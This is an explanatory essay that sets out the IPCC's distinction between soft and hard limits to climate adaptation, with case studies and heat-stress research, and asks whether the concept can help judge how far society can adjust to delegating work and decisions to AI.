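# Soft and hard limits to adaptation: the IPCC's distinction and society's ability to adjust to AI

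## Adaptation to climate change and adjustment to AI

In climate research, a limit to adaptation is the point at which people can no longer protect something they value from an intolerable risk by adjusting to it. A farming district may cope with hotter summers for decades by changing its crops and irrigation, until the summers become so hot that neither keeps the farms going. Researchers call the limit soft if a way of coping may exist but is not currently available to the district, and hard if no way exists. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate science for governments, uses both terms.

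People are now adjusting to another large change as they hand work, and some decisions, to artificial intelligence. Nobody knows how far this can go before the usual ways of coping (training staff, checking output, writing new rules) stop being enough. Climate researchers have spent years on a similar question, and understanding their answers requires some background on the IPCC and its approach to risk.

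### The IPCC and its Sixth Assessment Report

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It does no research. Hundreds of volunteer scientists summarize what the published literature supports, and thousands of other experts review the drafts. The panel consists of representatives of its member states, of which there were 195 in January 2024. The fact sheet *What is the IPCC?* (IPCC, 2024) describes the assessments as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Their authors may set out what different responses would do, but they do not tell a government which one to choose. This restraint is awkward when assessing limits to adaptation, because whether a risk is tolerable is partly a value judgement.

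The IPCC works in cycles of several years. The seventh began in July 2023, so the Sixth Assessment Report, or AR6, is the latest complete one. Three working groups each wrote a volume of it. Working Group I covered the physical science, and Working Group III covered ways of cutting emissions. Working Group II covered what climate change is doing to people and ecosystems, who is most at risk, what people have done to adapt and where adaptation reaches its limits. Its volume came out in 2022 and has 18 chapters and seven shorter cross-chapter papers, which draw on literature accepted for publication by 1 September 2021. In *Summary for Policymakers*, the short version for governments, Pörtner, Roberts and colleagues put the number of key risks in the volume at 127.

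IPCC reports often end sentences with italicized phrases such as *medium confidence*, which have fixed meanings. *Point of Departure and Key Concepts* (Ara Begum, Lempert and colleagues, 2022), the opening chapter of the Working Group II volume, explains how author teams choose them. For each finding, a team first considers what evidence exists, how good it is, and whether independent lines of evidence point the same way. It then considers how far experts agree. If evidence and agreement together are too weak to support a confidence level, the team reports only the state of each. Otherwise it combines them into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Where the evidence also supports numbers, the team can add a likelihood, expressed in words that each stand for a range of probabilities. For example, *likely* means 66 to 100% and *very likely* means 90 to 100%.

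Confidence describes how well founded a finding is, while likelihood describes how probable an outcome is. Working Group II mostly uses confidence because its evidence comes from many disciplines and seldom yields a clean probability. Pörtner and colleagues have very high confidence that about half of the species studied worldwide have shifted towards the poles or, on land, uphill. They have only medium confidence that climate change has already driven the first species to extinction. They have low confidence in global estimates of economic damage because the estimates are neither comparable nor robust enough. This low grade is a reason not to rely heavily on any one figure, rather than a sign that the damage will be small.

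### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The IPCC defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences for people or ecosystems, and analyses it in three parts. A hazard is an event or trend that may cause harm, such as a flood or a slow rise in sea level. Exposure is the presence of people, livelihoods, ecosystems or property in places the hazard could reach. Vulnerability is their tendency to be harmed if the hazard reaches them, and it includes a lack of capacity to cope and adapt.

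During a heat wave in a city, the heat is the hazard, and everyone who lives there is exposed to it. But a healthy thirty-year-old in a cooled office is much less vulnerable than an eighty-year-old woman living alone on the top floor of an old apartment block. Two equally hot cities, or two people on the same street, can therefore face very different risks.

Ara Begum and colleagues write of "dynamic interactions" among the three parts of risk, which change over time and affect one another. Some effects cancel out. When others grow disproportionately, or one event sets off the next, adding up the separate risks gives the wrong total. Multiplying the three parts as if they were numbers correctly shows that there is no risk if any part is zero, but it is otherwise misleading because it leaves out these interactions.

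AR6 also puts new emphasis on a fourth element, the responses themselves. A measure against climate risk can fail, or it can work but damage something else. An air conditioner may save the woman on the top floor, but if a coal plant supplies its electricity, it also adds to the emissions that make heat waves worse. Climate researchers use "maladaptation" for responses that leave people worse off, now or later.

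### Mitigation and adaptation

The two main responses to climate risk are mitigation, which reduces the hazards by cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and adaptation, which reduces exposure and vulnerability. In *Technical Summary*, the longer digest of the same volume, Pörtner, Roberts and colleagues define adaptation in human systems as adjustment to the actual or expected climate, to moderate harm or exploit opportunities. Closing coal plants is an example of mitigation, while examples of adaptation include raising a port's sea wall and planting a crop that the old climate would not have allowed.

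Adaptation can happen before or after harm occurs, and it can be incremental or transformational. Incremental adaptation keeps a system's basic features, as when a port adds another half metre to its sea wall, while transformational adaptation changes them, as when the town behind the wall moves inland. A community that has reached the limits of incremental adaptation may still be able to adapt through transformation, though this would require sacrifices.

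Governments can measure cuts in emissions in tonnes, but adaptation has no comparable unit. Ara Begum and colleagues acknowledge that its goals are harder to define and measure than those of mitigation, that its success depends more on local circumstances, and that it is often hard to say which activities count as adaptation at all. Researchers have begun to compile inventories of adaptation plans around the world, but information on whether the plans work remains scarce, a finding that Ara Begum and colleagues rate as high confidence. AI researchers might therefore borrow well-developed concepts from the field, but its measurements are rather patchy.

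How well adaptation works also depends on how much mitigation has already happened. Pörtner and colleagues conclude that if global warming exceeds 1.5°C, then for many risks the opportunities to adapt will probably narrow and the measures will probably become less effective. The average global temperature from 2011 to 2020 was 1.09°C above its late nineteenth-century level. Pörtner and colleagues add that the capacity to adapt is already significantly limited in many places.

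### Why limits matter to policy

If people could adapt to any amount of warming at a cost they were willing to pay, a main reason for cutting emissions would weaken. Governments might still cut them, since mitigation could be cheaper, or since many of those who would have to adapt did little to cause the problem. But they would be choosing between two ways to protect the same things. If adaptation has a limit, only mitigation can protect those things beyond it, and people will lose them if mitigation comes too late.

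*Limits to adaptation* (Dow, Berkhout, Preston and colleagues, 2013) proposed an approach that starts from a particular actor, a person or community with something to protect, and the risks that actor faces. A temperature threshold matters only through its effects on that actor. The approach is intended to help identify and anticipate limits, and to inform the debate over how society should respond to climate change.

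Berkhout put the policy point more bluntly in an interview for Carbon Brief's *How much are we willing to adapt to climate change*. In Berkhout's view, people should be able to adapt to some changes but never to all the losses that climate change brings, and as impacts grow, people will at some stage judge the losses intolerable. Policymakers therefore need some definition of "intolerable" to decide how much risk to accept. Carbon Brief also discusses rice in Thailand, where temperatures in 2011 rose so high that yields began to dip. A dip in yield can be physically measured. Whether it amounts to a limit depends on what the farmers can still do about it and on how much loss they and their country will tolerate, and no instrument can measure that tolerance.

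Pörtner and colleagues state with high confidence that more frequent and intense weather and climate extremes have already pushed some natural and human systems beyond their ability to adapt, with some irreversible results.

### How much work people have handed to AI

AI delegation means giving AI systems tasks, judgements or decisions that people used to handle themselves. It is narrower than AI use. Someone who asks a chatbot for synonyms uses AI but delegates almost nothing. A manager who lets a system pick which job applicants to interview has delegated a decision, even if the manager uses the software only once a month. Some AI companies use the same word for their own work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems".

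The broadest recent figures measure AI use in American workplaces. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of US employees in which 16% used AI at work every day, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but between 8% and 17% in most other sectors. While 49% of employees said that their organisation had integrated AI into its practices, only 26% said that it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. In May 2026, among employees whose organisations had adopted AI, 65% saw a positive effect on their productivity, but just 14% strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done.

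Software is much further along. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google has handed over most of the writing, but its engineers still approve the code, at least formally. In a survey by the software firm Sonar, 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes notes that the two figures cover different work and that the share for the whole industry has not been measured.

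AI's recorded use in work has gone furthest inside the AI laboratories. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic announced this figure in September 2026. It is the only one of the figures here that comes close to measuring judgement, because leading research involves more than typing it up. METR, an outside evaluator, examined the company between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the evaluators. METR guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the speedup, mostly by helping human researchers. It did not find that AI could make highly significant contributions to the most important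 parts of training a model entirely on its own, although researchers at the company spoke of "signs of life".

By these measures, which are broadly consistent, delegation to AI is shallow across most of the economy, deep in programming, and deepest among the people who build the systems. But they don't track delegated decisions, such as who gets a loan, which patient sees a specialist first, or what a ministry recommends. Gallup's question does not distinguish between using AI to polish an email and letting it make a decision, and lines of code measure only output. This gap matters for a theory of limits because a society can hand over much of its typing while keeping nearly all of its authority, and it could also hand over much of its authority while still doing most of the typing itself.

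### The question about AI

The climate distinction between mitigation and adaptation applies fairly well to AI. Mitigation would mean acting on the source of the risk, by changing which capabilities companies build or how fast those capabilities spread. Adaptation would mean everything people do to live well with the capabilities that exist, from retraining clerks to rewriting liability law. Governments and companies are already arguing about mitigation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and where the computing power goes. It offers these measures as the world, in its words, "considers slowing the pace of frontier AI development".

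The reasoning about limits would also apply to AI. If people can adjust to any amount of delegation, the case for slowing down is much weaker, and the sensible course is to spend on adjustment. If adjustment fails beyond some point, people need to know roughly where that point is while they can still stop short of it. The question is whether they can use the climate terms to identify when adjustment to AI delegation stops working. The IPCC wrote its definitions for floods and failing harvests, so applying them to AI is an analogy that may fail in places.

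The concept of limits to adaptation is hardest to apply to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. A sudden takeover would be easy to notice, but a slow loss is harder to see because each step can look like successful adaptation. For example, a firm may do better after letting an AI system set its prices, and an agency may do better after letting one draft its rules. To be useful here, a concept of limits has to identify the step after which people can no longer secure what they were trying to protect, even if nothing appears to fail at that point.

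## How the IPCC defines soft and hard limits

In *Key Risks Across Sectors and Regions*, the AR6 chapter that deals with limits, O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues define a limit to adaptation as the point at which an actor's objectives, or a system's needs, "cannot be secured from intolerable risks through adaptive actions". Anyone who claims that a community has reached a limit therefore has to specify who is adapting, what they are trying to keep, what level of risk to it they would find intolerable, and which ways of reducing that risk are left. If any of these four changes, the limit may move or disappear.

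The actor can be anything from a household to a state, and actors in the same place can reach their limits at different times. Along the eroding riverbanks of Bangladesh, wealthier farmers change their planting times and grow different crops. Poorer households have little access to the credit they would need to do the same. They garden around the house and keep animals, but this does not bring in enough to live on, so they are more likely to look for work off the farm or to leave. O'Neill and colleagues count small and landless farm households as already approaching a soft limit.

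### Acceptable, tolerable and intolerable risk

The word "intolerable" comes from general research on risk. In 2002, Klinke and Renn published a scheme for judging risks. Dow and colleagues adapted it to climate change, and Dow (2013) explains the adapted version in a set of slides. An acceptable risk is so low that nobody sees a need to reduce it further. A tolerable risk comes with an activity that people consider worthwhile, but keeping the risk within reasonable bounds takes effort. The flood risk from farming a fertile flood plain behind a well-kept levee would be an example. An intolerable risk is one that, despite efforts to adapt, breaches a norm that a society has negotiated, such as the availability of clean drinking water, or a value, such as the survival of a way of life.

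Some risk nearly always remains after people have adapted, and the IPCC calls this residual risk. The levee, for example, may still fail in an exceptional storm. The farmers reach a limit only when the residual risk exceeds what they or their society will tolerate and they have no further way to reduce it. They could also decide to tolerate more risk, but that would not protect anything.

O'Neill and colleagues describe intolerable risks as those for which people have no practicable or affordable way to avoid "unreasonable risks". Their definition of a limit is therefore partly redundant, because "intolerable" already implies a lack of options. This is fairly harmless as long as somebody still has to decide which risks are unreasonable, which they leave to the values of the society concerned.

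Juhola, Bouwer and colleagues (2024), in *A new dynamic framework is required to assess adaptation limits*, try to make the judgement less arbitrary. They propose a scale that begins with basic human needs and the ecosystem functions on which survival depends, moves to a society's well-being, and ends with governance, democracy and social justice. Researchers would use measurable indicators at each level to estimate how close a society is to a limit. Juhola and colleagues concede that different weightings would probably give significantly different results. Their scale is still useful for thinking about AI because it includes democratic government among the things a society may fail to secure, and much of what people fear losing to AI is political rather than physical.

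### From two papers to the IPCC's definition

Dow, Berkhout and Preston worked on two papers about limits in 2013. Dow and Berkhout quote the definition from one of them in a piece for an online research seminar, and it is almost identical to the one the IPCC still uses. The IPCC adopted it in its Fifth Assessment Report (AR5) in 2014. Several people, including Berkhout, Klein, Midgley and Preston, worked on both that paper and AR5, which helps explain the continuity. AR5 added the phrase about a system's needs. A coral reef has no objectives but needs water below a certain temperature, so the added phrase extends the definition to reefs and forests as well as farmers.

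In the review comments that the IPCC (2013) published on the AR5 chapter, one reader called the definition short but "very general" and open to many interpretations. The IPCC kept the wording, and Juhola and colleagues find that it has remained largely unchallenged since. They also find that research on limits in human societies has made little progress over ten years. The definition's generality may explain both findings, because it makes the definition hard to disagree with and hard to apply.

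When adaptation reaches a limit depends greatly on who is adapting and what they want to achieve. Dow and colleagues draw on the case of rice, whose yields fall when nights get warmer. A farmer who wants to keep growing one variety in one field may reach a limit early. A neighbour who only wants to keep farming can sow at a different time or plant something else, and a government that wants enough rice for its citizens can import it.

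The other case is Greenland, where Norse farmers settled in the late tenth century. As the climate cooled, they ate more seal and relied less on their livestock. This kept the settlements going for generations, but by the later fifteenth century they were empty. Historians still argue about how much of this the climate caused. Inuit hunters lived in Greenland through the same cold, so the island was still habitable, but the Norse could no longer secure their own way of life, with its farms and its ties to Europe.

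### Soft and hard limits

O'Neill and colleagues write that a soft limit may change over time, as further options become practicable or affordable, but a hard limit will not, because no further adaptive action is possible. For soft limits, the IPCC's *Annex II Glossary* (2022) describes only the actor's situation today, in which options "may exist but are currently not available", while O'Neill and colleagues' chapter describes how that situation may develop. Calling a limit soft can therefore involve a forecast that more options will become available. If none does, people may have been at a hard limit all along without knowing it.

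Soft limits occur mostly in human systems, partly because people can do something about what constrains them. Hard limits occur mostly in nature. For example, O'Neill and colleagues have high confidence that restoring and managing coral reefs will no longer be effective beyond 2°C of warming. But people can face hard limits too. O'Neill and colleagues also have high confidence that people and health systems in Europe will be unable to adapt to the heat above 3°C of warming.

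### Constraints

A constraint, which many researchers call a barrier, is anything that makes adaptation harder to plan or carry out. The Bangladeshi households' lack of credit is a constraint, and it would remain one even if gardening and keeping a few animals earned them a decent living. It leads to a limit only because the options they still have don't provide that living.

The final draft of the AR5 chapter (IPCC, 2013) already had separate headings for eight kinds of constraint. O'Neill and colleagues use much the same eight, and the examples below come from their chapter.

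| Kind of constraint | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Existing livelihoods, the structure of the economy, people's chances of moving up in it | East African farmers with small plots earn too little to invest in protection against drought or floods |
| Social and cultural | Norms, identity, beliefs, attachment to a place, social support | Religious beliefs and attachment to home make some island communities reluctant to relocate |
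| Human capacity | Skills, training and the ability to set goals and pursue them over time | African institutions lack people who can analyse threats and impacts |
| Governance, institutions and policy | Laws, procedures and how well institutions work | Conservation rules in Nepal restrict traditional grazing in national parks |
| Financial | Lack of money | Samoa can afford sea walls only in certain places |
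| Information, awareness and technology | Lack of knowledge or tools, or of access to them | Island communities often find climate information only in English |
| Physical | Physical obstacles | An island has too little high ground for its buildings |
| Biological and climatic | Temperature, rainfall, salinity, acidity, extreme weather | Heatwaves in South Asia leave farmers less able to carry out adaptation work |

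O'Neill and colleagues have high confidence that financial and governance constraints matter most across regions and sectors. They also have high confidence that constraints which look easy to remove one at a time can combine into a soft limit that is difficult to overcome. For example, a loan will not help a farmer much if she lacks secure title to her land and information about which crops will survive.

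Climate change can also tighten the constraints. Storms and failed harvests use up money people would have spent on adapting, and countries more vulnerable to climate change pay more to borrow. Some analyses suggest that economies recover from a disaster after two years on average, while others find economic effects of cyclones 15 to 20 years later. O'Neill and colleagues have high confidence that climate impacts may worsen financial constraints, but only medium confidence that this contributes to actors reaching soft limits.

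### Boigu Island

O'Neill and colleagues show how constraints and limits fit together using the example of Boigu, an Australian island in the Torres Strait where McNamara and colleagues had studied how residents cope with coastal erosion and a rising sea. The residents' objective is to keep their livelihoods and way of life on the island. Its seawall and drains do not protect it adequately at high tide, so people have raised their houses, but that has not been enough either. After a flood, salt water stands for long periods, damages infrastructure and makes the soil saltier, and people worry about their health. The island has very little higher ground where they could move buildings, and they lack the money, technical means and staff to improve the coastal defences.

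These constraints are leading to a soft limit. If the residents have only their present measures, the risk will become unreasonable as the sea rises. Outside funding and engineering help could remove the limit by providing stronger coastal protection and better drainage, which would let the community keep its objective. But as the sea rose further, the new defences would become less effective, and the residents would reach another soft limit if they could not overcome the constraints again.

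O'Neill and colleagues then suppose that the hazards intensify and nobody addresses the constraints or takes further measures. The area could become uninhabitable. This would be a hard limit, because nothing would then allow the community to sustain its way of life in its present location. The residents might have to give up the objective of staying and try instead to make a living somewhere less exposed. Even this change could be difficult, because they have a strong sense of place and have said that they do not want to move.

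Everything after the raising of the houses is a projection, so Boigu illustrates how limits might follow one another but is not evidence that anyone there has reached a hard one. The projected hard limit comes at the end of a period in which people could have acted and did not. Whether a limit is hard can thus depend on what people did earlier, and the chapter's summary mentions preventing "soft limits from becoming hard". Money for drainage may save the settlement if it arrives in time, but the same sum a few decades later may achieve nothing. This may be the scheme's most important consequence for policy, because a government that sees a limit as soft may wrongly conclude that it can wait.

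### Social values and hard limits

O'Neill and colleagues call limits to adaptation "socially constructed", because values determine which risks are reasonable and because the available options vary so much across and within societies. Yet they also state that hard limits do not change. Both can be true if "hard" refers only to the options. A limit is then hard only in relation to a stated objective, because nothing people do will achieve that objective at their current tolerance for risk. If they change the objective or accept more risk, the limit may disappear even though their options have not changed.

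This matters a great deal for people but hardly at all for coral, because a reef's needs do not depend on anyone's opinion. Growing organic cotton is one way to adapt in Africa, and the chapter counts the scarcity of land for it as a hard limit. Farmers cannot make more land, but a farmer who has to give up on organic cotton may still have several other ways to make a living.

The chapter does not apply the labels entirely consistently. O'Neill and colleagues class a lack of irrigation water in Europe above 3°C as a soft limit, but expect hard limits in Asia if the water supply cannot meet agricultural demand. They also write that retreat from the coast will reach hard limits as land becomes scarcer and less affordable, although a lack of affordable options is supposed to make a limit soft. There may be good reasons for each decision. European farmers, for instance, might have alternatives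 to irrigation. But readers cannot tell from the label alone which objective is out of reach, or whether the obstacle is physical or financial.

Working Group III, which deals with cutting emissions, used a different definition. The final draft of its glossary defines adaptation limits as the change in climate at which adaptation cannot prevent "damaging impacts and further risk". This leaves out the actor, the objective and the intolerable risk. One advantage of defining a limit as an amount of climate change is that modellers could look for it on a temperature scale. But rich and poor farmers on the same Bangladeshi riverbank would have the same limit. And since even modest warming does some damage that adaptation cannot prevent, the world would already have passed many limits, including some that matter to hardly anyone.

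A limit in this sense also applies only to climate. The Working Group II definition could, at least in principle, apply to other changes, because wherever people adjust to a change, someone has something to protect and a range of possible actions.

### Whether a soft limit is only a barrier

Some researchers, including Eisenack and Hinkel, reject the idea of a soft limit. In their view, only a boundary that nobody can cross should count as a limit. Obstacles that arise from a society's values and institutions are barriers, which people could in theory overcome with more resources and effort. The objection has some force, because a government that calls a shortage of money a limit can make its own budget decision look unavoidable. O'Neill and colleagues also report that policymakers in the Caribbean and the Indian Ocean treat constraints and soft limits as the same thing.

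The reply is that a soft limit can be absolute for the people who face it now. A family whose fields flood this year cannot shelter behind a dyke that a better-funded government might build in ten years, and what the family loses may not come back. Juhola and colleagues call soft limits "contemporary limits" to reflect this dependence on time. Biesbroek and colleagues distinguish optimists, who see barriers as problems that people can solve through better management, from pessimists, who see them as built into the system and very hard to remove. Researchers who defend the idea of soft limits are closer to the pessimists. They point out that even some optimists increasingly accept that a barrier may be possible to overcome in theory but very unlikely to be overcome in practice.

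The defenders seem to have the better argument, provided they say whose limit they mean and when it applies. Researchers can check the claim that smallholders in a particular district currently have no way to protect their harvest. The claim that "agriculture faces a soft limit" is much harder to check, and it invites the confusion that Eisenack and Hinkel complain about. Without the term, researchers would also have no word for the difference between a household that finds adapting expensive and one that has run out of things to try.

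### Transformation and changed objectives

An actor at a soft limit can sometimes get past it by making a bigger change. In AR5, the IPCC discussed transformational adaptation as a response to limits. In AR6, O'Neill and colleagues add that both incremental and transformational adaptation can open further options after a system reaches a soft limit. The boundary between incremental and transformational adaptation is not sharp, since incremental changes sometimes add up to a transformation, according to the IPCC's glossary.

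Farming in Asia and the Pacific shows what transformation could involve. According to a study that O'Neill and colleagues cite, nearly half of the region's maize, 18% of its potatoes and 8% of its rice would have to move elsewhere or grow under new cropping systems as temperatures rise. Cassava and sweet potato cope better. A farmer who had run out of ways to protect her maize might switch to cassava, which would change the farm's basic character but let her keep farming the land. O'Neill and colleagues have high confidence that there is little evidence of transformation so far, and that most of the responses in the scientific literature are minor modifications of usual practice or measures against extreme weather.

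Transformation also has to serve the actor's original objective. According to O'Neill and colleagues, a limit has occurred once people have abandoned or transformed that objective. This rule is awkward to apply to relocation. The chapter treats relocation as a form of transformational adaptation, but adds that for islanders it may mean giving up the objective of remaining where they are, and therefore exceeding a limit. In Botswana, the government decided to move hundreds of residents permanently from a flood-prone area to dry land nearby. Some stayed on the dry land, while others went only temporarily, against instructions. If the aim was to keep people safe from floods, permanent relocation worked as an adaptation, but the residents who went back presumably had a different aim.

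Whether people have reached a limit therefore depends largely on how broadly their objective is stated. If the people of Boigu want to stay on Boigu, having to leave means they have reached a limit, but if they want above all to remain a community that can support itself, leaving may be a successful adaptation. An analyst could remove almost any limit by choosing a broad enough objective, such as survival, or create one by choosing a very narrow objective, and the IPCC's definition does not prevent this. The obvious safeguard is to let the actors state their own objective and to write it down before there is pressure to change it.

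Even then, people may change their minds for good reasons. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that objectives may shift as a society's values change, but say only that this adds "further complexity" to assessing limits. A forced change can look the same from outside as a free one, since a fishing village may empty because the sea has made it unsafe or because young people prefer the city. Dow and Berkhout write that an actor at a limit may "choose to give up farming", but the actor makes that choice when no practicable alternative is left.

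A rough test, which is not the IPCC's, is whether people would return to their old objective if the risk went away. An islander who would go home as soon as the sea fell has met a limit. Her grandson grew up on the mainland and does not want to live on the island. By this test he has not met a limit, but perhaps only because the move made him someone who does not miss the island. In cases like his, an assessor would need to know both what people want now and what their grandparents were trying to keep.

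## How climate researchers establish that a limit has been reached

To show that a community has reached a limit, researchers need evidence that a risk has become intolerable to its members and that they have no way left to reduce it. The second part is usually harder because researchers have to rule out every remaining option. Biologists studying a coral reef can measure the water temperature and count the dead coral, but researchers studying a farming village have to find out what the farmers have tried, what else they could try and what they could pay for. AR6's findings on limits are therefore much firmer for nature than for people.

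### The limits that AR6 reports

Pörtner and colleagues have high confidence that some ecosystems have already reached hard limits, including some warm-water coral reefs, coastal wetlands, rainforests, and polar and mountain ecosystems. They also have high confidence that people have reached soft limits to some kinds of adaptation, but only medium confidence about which people. They name coastal households on small islands and in low-lying parts of Australasia, and smallholder farmers in Africa, Asia, Europe, and Central and South America. The lower confidence makes sense, since it takes less evidence to show that some people have reached a soft limit than to show that smallholders across most of the world have.

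Samoa is a typical case from the IPCC chapter by O'Neill and colleagues. Samoans have built sea walls against erosion, but swells, cyclones and ordinary waves wear the walls down, and the cost of upgrading and extending them leaves many communities unprotected. People have also replanted native trees along the coast, but large swells often destroy them, and the flooding continues. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that Samoa is already experiencing soft limits, but they do not discuss whether Samoans find the remaining risk intolerable, which their own definition of a limit requires.

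Pörtner and colleagues add that people can overcome these soft limits by addressing the constraints behind them. But they also have high confidence that current funding for adaptation is insufficient, especially in developing countries. The overwhelming majority of tracked climate finance goes to mitigation. A soft limit may therefore remain in place for lack of funding.

AR6 ties future limits to levels of global warming. The table combines projections from Pörtner and colleagues and from O'Neill and colleagues.

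| Global warming | What reaches a limit | Kind of limit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1.5°C | The ability of species on land and in water to adapt by themselves | Hard | High |
| From 1.5°C | Measures against heat stress and heat deaths, especially in warm regions | Soft and hard | High |
| From 1.5°C | Coastal protection that relies on reefs, mangroves and marshes | Hard | Medium |
| Above 1.5°C | Fresh water on small islands and in regions that depend on glaciers and snowmelt | Potentially hard | Medium |
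| By 2°C | Several staple crops in many growing areas, particularly in the tropics | Soft | High |
| Beyond 2°C | Many African land species, which will lack a suitable climate by 2100 even if they move | Hard | High |
| By 3°C | Some water management measures in many regions | Soft | Medium |
| By 3°C | Some water management measures in parts of Europe | Hard | Medium |
| At 3°C | Artificial snow for European ski resorts | Soft | High |
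| At 4.5°C | Human survival of peak temperatures across most of South Asia | Soft and hard | Low |

Some of these entries are less settled than they look. Pörtner and colleagues confine the hard limits on water management at 3°C to parts of Europe, while O'Neill and colleagues project hard limits at that level without naming a region. For crops, O'Neill and colleagues add a hard limit to the soft one, because beyond 2°C new varieties will no longer offset the losses in global production. The soft and hard limits can both be right, because breeding is only one way of adapting, and a farmer who has exhausted it may still be able to irrigate or plant a different crop.

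The date at which the world reaches a given level of warming depends on emissions. O'Neill and colleagues expect the freshwater supplies of small islands to reach a hard limit by 2060 with moderate emissions, by 2040 with high emissions, and by 2030 with high emissions and ice sheet collapse.

Researchers also cannot identify a limit from damage alone. Pörtner and colleagues have high confidence that even effective adaptation does not prevent all losses, and that some occur before people reach any limit. For crops, O'Neill and colleagues put the combined cost of adaptation and remaining damage at $63 billion with 1.5°C of warming, $80 billion with 2°C and $128 billion with 3°C. The cost grows faster as the world warms, but researchers would have to study crop breeding itself to establish that it reaches a limit at 2°C.

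### The research behind the findings

O'Neill and colleagues rate the evidence for limits across regions and sectors as medium and the agreement among researchers as high. They have high confidence that much of this evidence is about constraints that may lead to a limit at some point, and that it includes little detail on how much social or environmental change it would take to reach that limit.

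Climate researchers judge whether a limit has been reached partly from a review of the academic literature that Thomas and colleagues published in 2021. The review used the Global Adaptation Mapping Initiative, a large collection of studies on how people are responding to climate change. The initiative's researchers searched three databases of academic papers and found 48,816 articles after removing duplicates. They screened 4,500 of these by hand and used the results to train a machine-learning program, which screened the rest. This left 2,032 articles, and readers rejected 350, mostly for having too little data. At least two people read and coded each of the remaining 1,682.

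Thomas and colleagues found information on constraints or limits in 1,239 of these papers and scored each one by how directly it dealt with limits.

| What the paper contains | Papers | Share of the 1,239 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints, with no link to a limit | 941 | 76% |
| Constraints that lead to a limit, in general terms | 289 | 23% |
| Details of a limit, such as the amount of change that would bring it about | 9 | 1% |

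The nine detailed papers make up about half a percent of the collection. They draw on surveys, interviews, focus groups and case studies, and mostly describe thresholds in words. One surveyed wheat farmers in Turkey, who can adapt by changing their sowing dates and varieties. According to O'Neill and colleagues, it found that poor access to credit and climate information would probably limit how much the farmers gained from these changes. A government could not determine from this finding how much warming the farmers can withstand.

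Another weakness of the review, which Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, is that the coders did not record separately whether a paper described the risks as tolerable or intolerable. A limit by definition involves intolerable risk, so some of the 298 papers that connect constraints with limits may describe people who found it hard to adapt but could live with the result.

The review could also undercount limits, because it covered adaptation that people had carried out. A family that had no options, did nothing and moved away is unlikely to appear in such a study, although it would be a clear case of a limit. The shortage of detailed papers is therefore weak evidence that limits are rare. It mainly reflects how seldom researchers have looked for limits or had the data to find them.

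The ratings that O'Neill and colleagues derive from this review are easy to misunderstand. They rate the evidence for a region and sector as high if more than 40% of the papers contain information on limits, and low if fewer than 20% do. A region with ten papers, five of which discuss limits, would rate high, while a region with a thousand papers, 150 of which discuss limits, would rate low. The rating measures how much of the literature is about limits and is a poor guide to the quality of the studies. Juhola and colleagues, who looked at the same review and several others, call the evidence on social limits "sparse and inconclusive", which seems fair. AR6's claim that some people have reached soft limits is plausible and supported by many case studies, but nobody could use it to predict where the next limit will be.

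### Heat and the human body

Researchers have come closest to measuring a human limit in studies of heat. They often use the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer with a wet cloth around its bulb and plenty of air moving past it. Evaporation from the cloth cools the bulb well below the air temperature when the air is dry, but not at all when the air is saturated. Sweat cools a person in much the same way, so the wet-bulb temperature indicates how much sweating can help.

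*An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) derives a limit from physics. A resting body produces about 100 watts of heat that it must lose. Heat flows only from warmer to cooler, so the skin must be cooler than the body's core, which stays near 37°C, and the surroundings must be able to cool the skin. Skin is normally at 35°C or below. If the wet-bulb temperature rises above 35°C, a person whose skin is at 35°C cannot lose heat, however much they sweat or however hard the wind blows. Their core temperature rises, and they die after some hours. Acclimatization does not help, because core temperature barely differs between people from hot and cold places.

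Sherwood and Huber then calculated how much global warming it would take for wet-bulb temperatures to pass 35°C. In weather data for 1999 to 2008, the wet-bulb temperature never exceeded 31°C anywhere, and they calculated that a rise of 5°C in the annual peaks would take some places past 35°C. In their climate model, the peaks rose by only 0.75°C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the rest of the planet. A 5°C rise in the peaks would therefore require about 7°C of global warming. The most common annual peak was between 26 and 27°C and would have to rise by about 8.5°C, which corresponds to between 11 and 12°C of global warming. At that point, the places where most people live today would sometimes be too hot to survive in.

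Sherwood and Huber did not test this on people, and they acknowledged that the 35°C figure could be off by a degree or two. They also thought it overstated what people can tolerate, since it assumes someone who is naked, soaked in water and resting in the shade in a gale. They conceded that air conditioning might keep such places habitable, but thought it unlikely to work for most of humanity, because billions of people could not afford it, it would not protect outdoor workers, and any power cut could kill. In the IPCC's terms, the 35°C threshold would be a hard limit for an unprotected body, but a household may face a soft limit, which a cheap air conditioner and a reliable power supply would remove.

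The first laboratory test of the threshold came twelve years later, in *Evaluating the 35C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (2022). It was part of a series of experiments at Pennsylvania State University, and *Maximal skin wettedness as a function of environment and metabolic rate* describes the procedure. Volunteers sat in a climate chamber and pedalled an exercise bicycle with no resistance, which takes about as much effort as the lightest daily activities. The researchers kept conditions constant for the first half hour, then raised either the temperature by 1°C or the humidity by a fixed step every five minutes. At first a volunteer's core temperature held steady. When it began to climb, the researchers recorded the conditions as the upper limit of the heat stress that the volunteer's body could offset.

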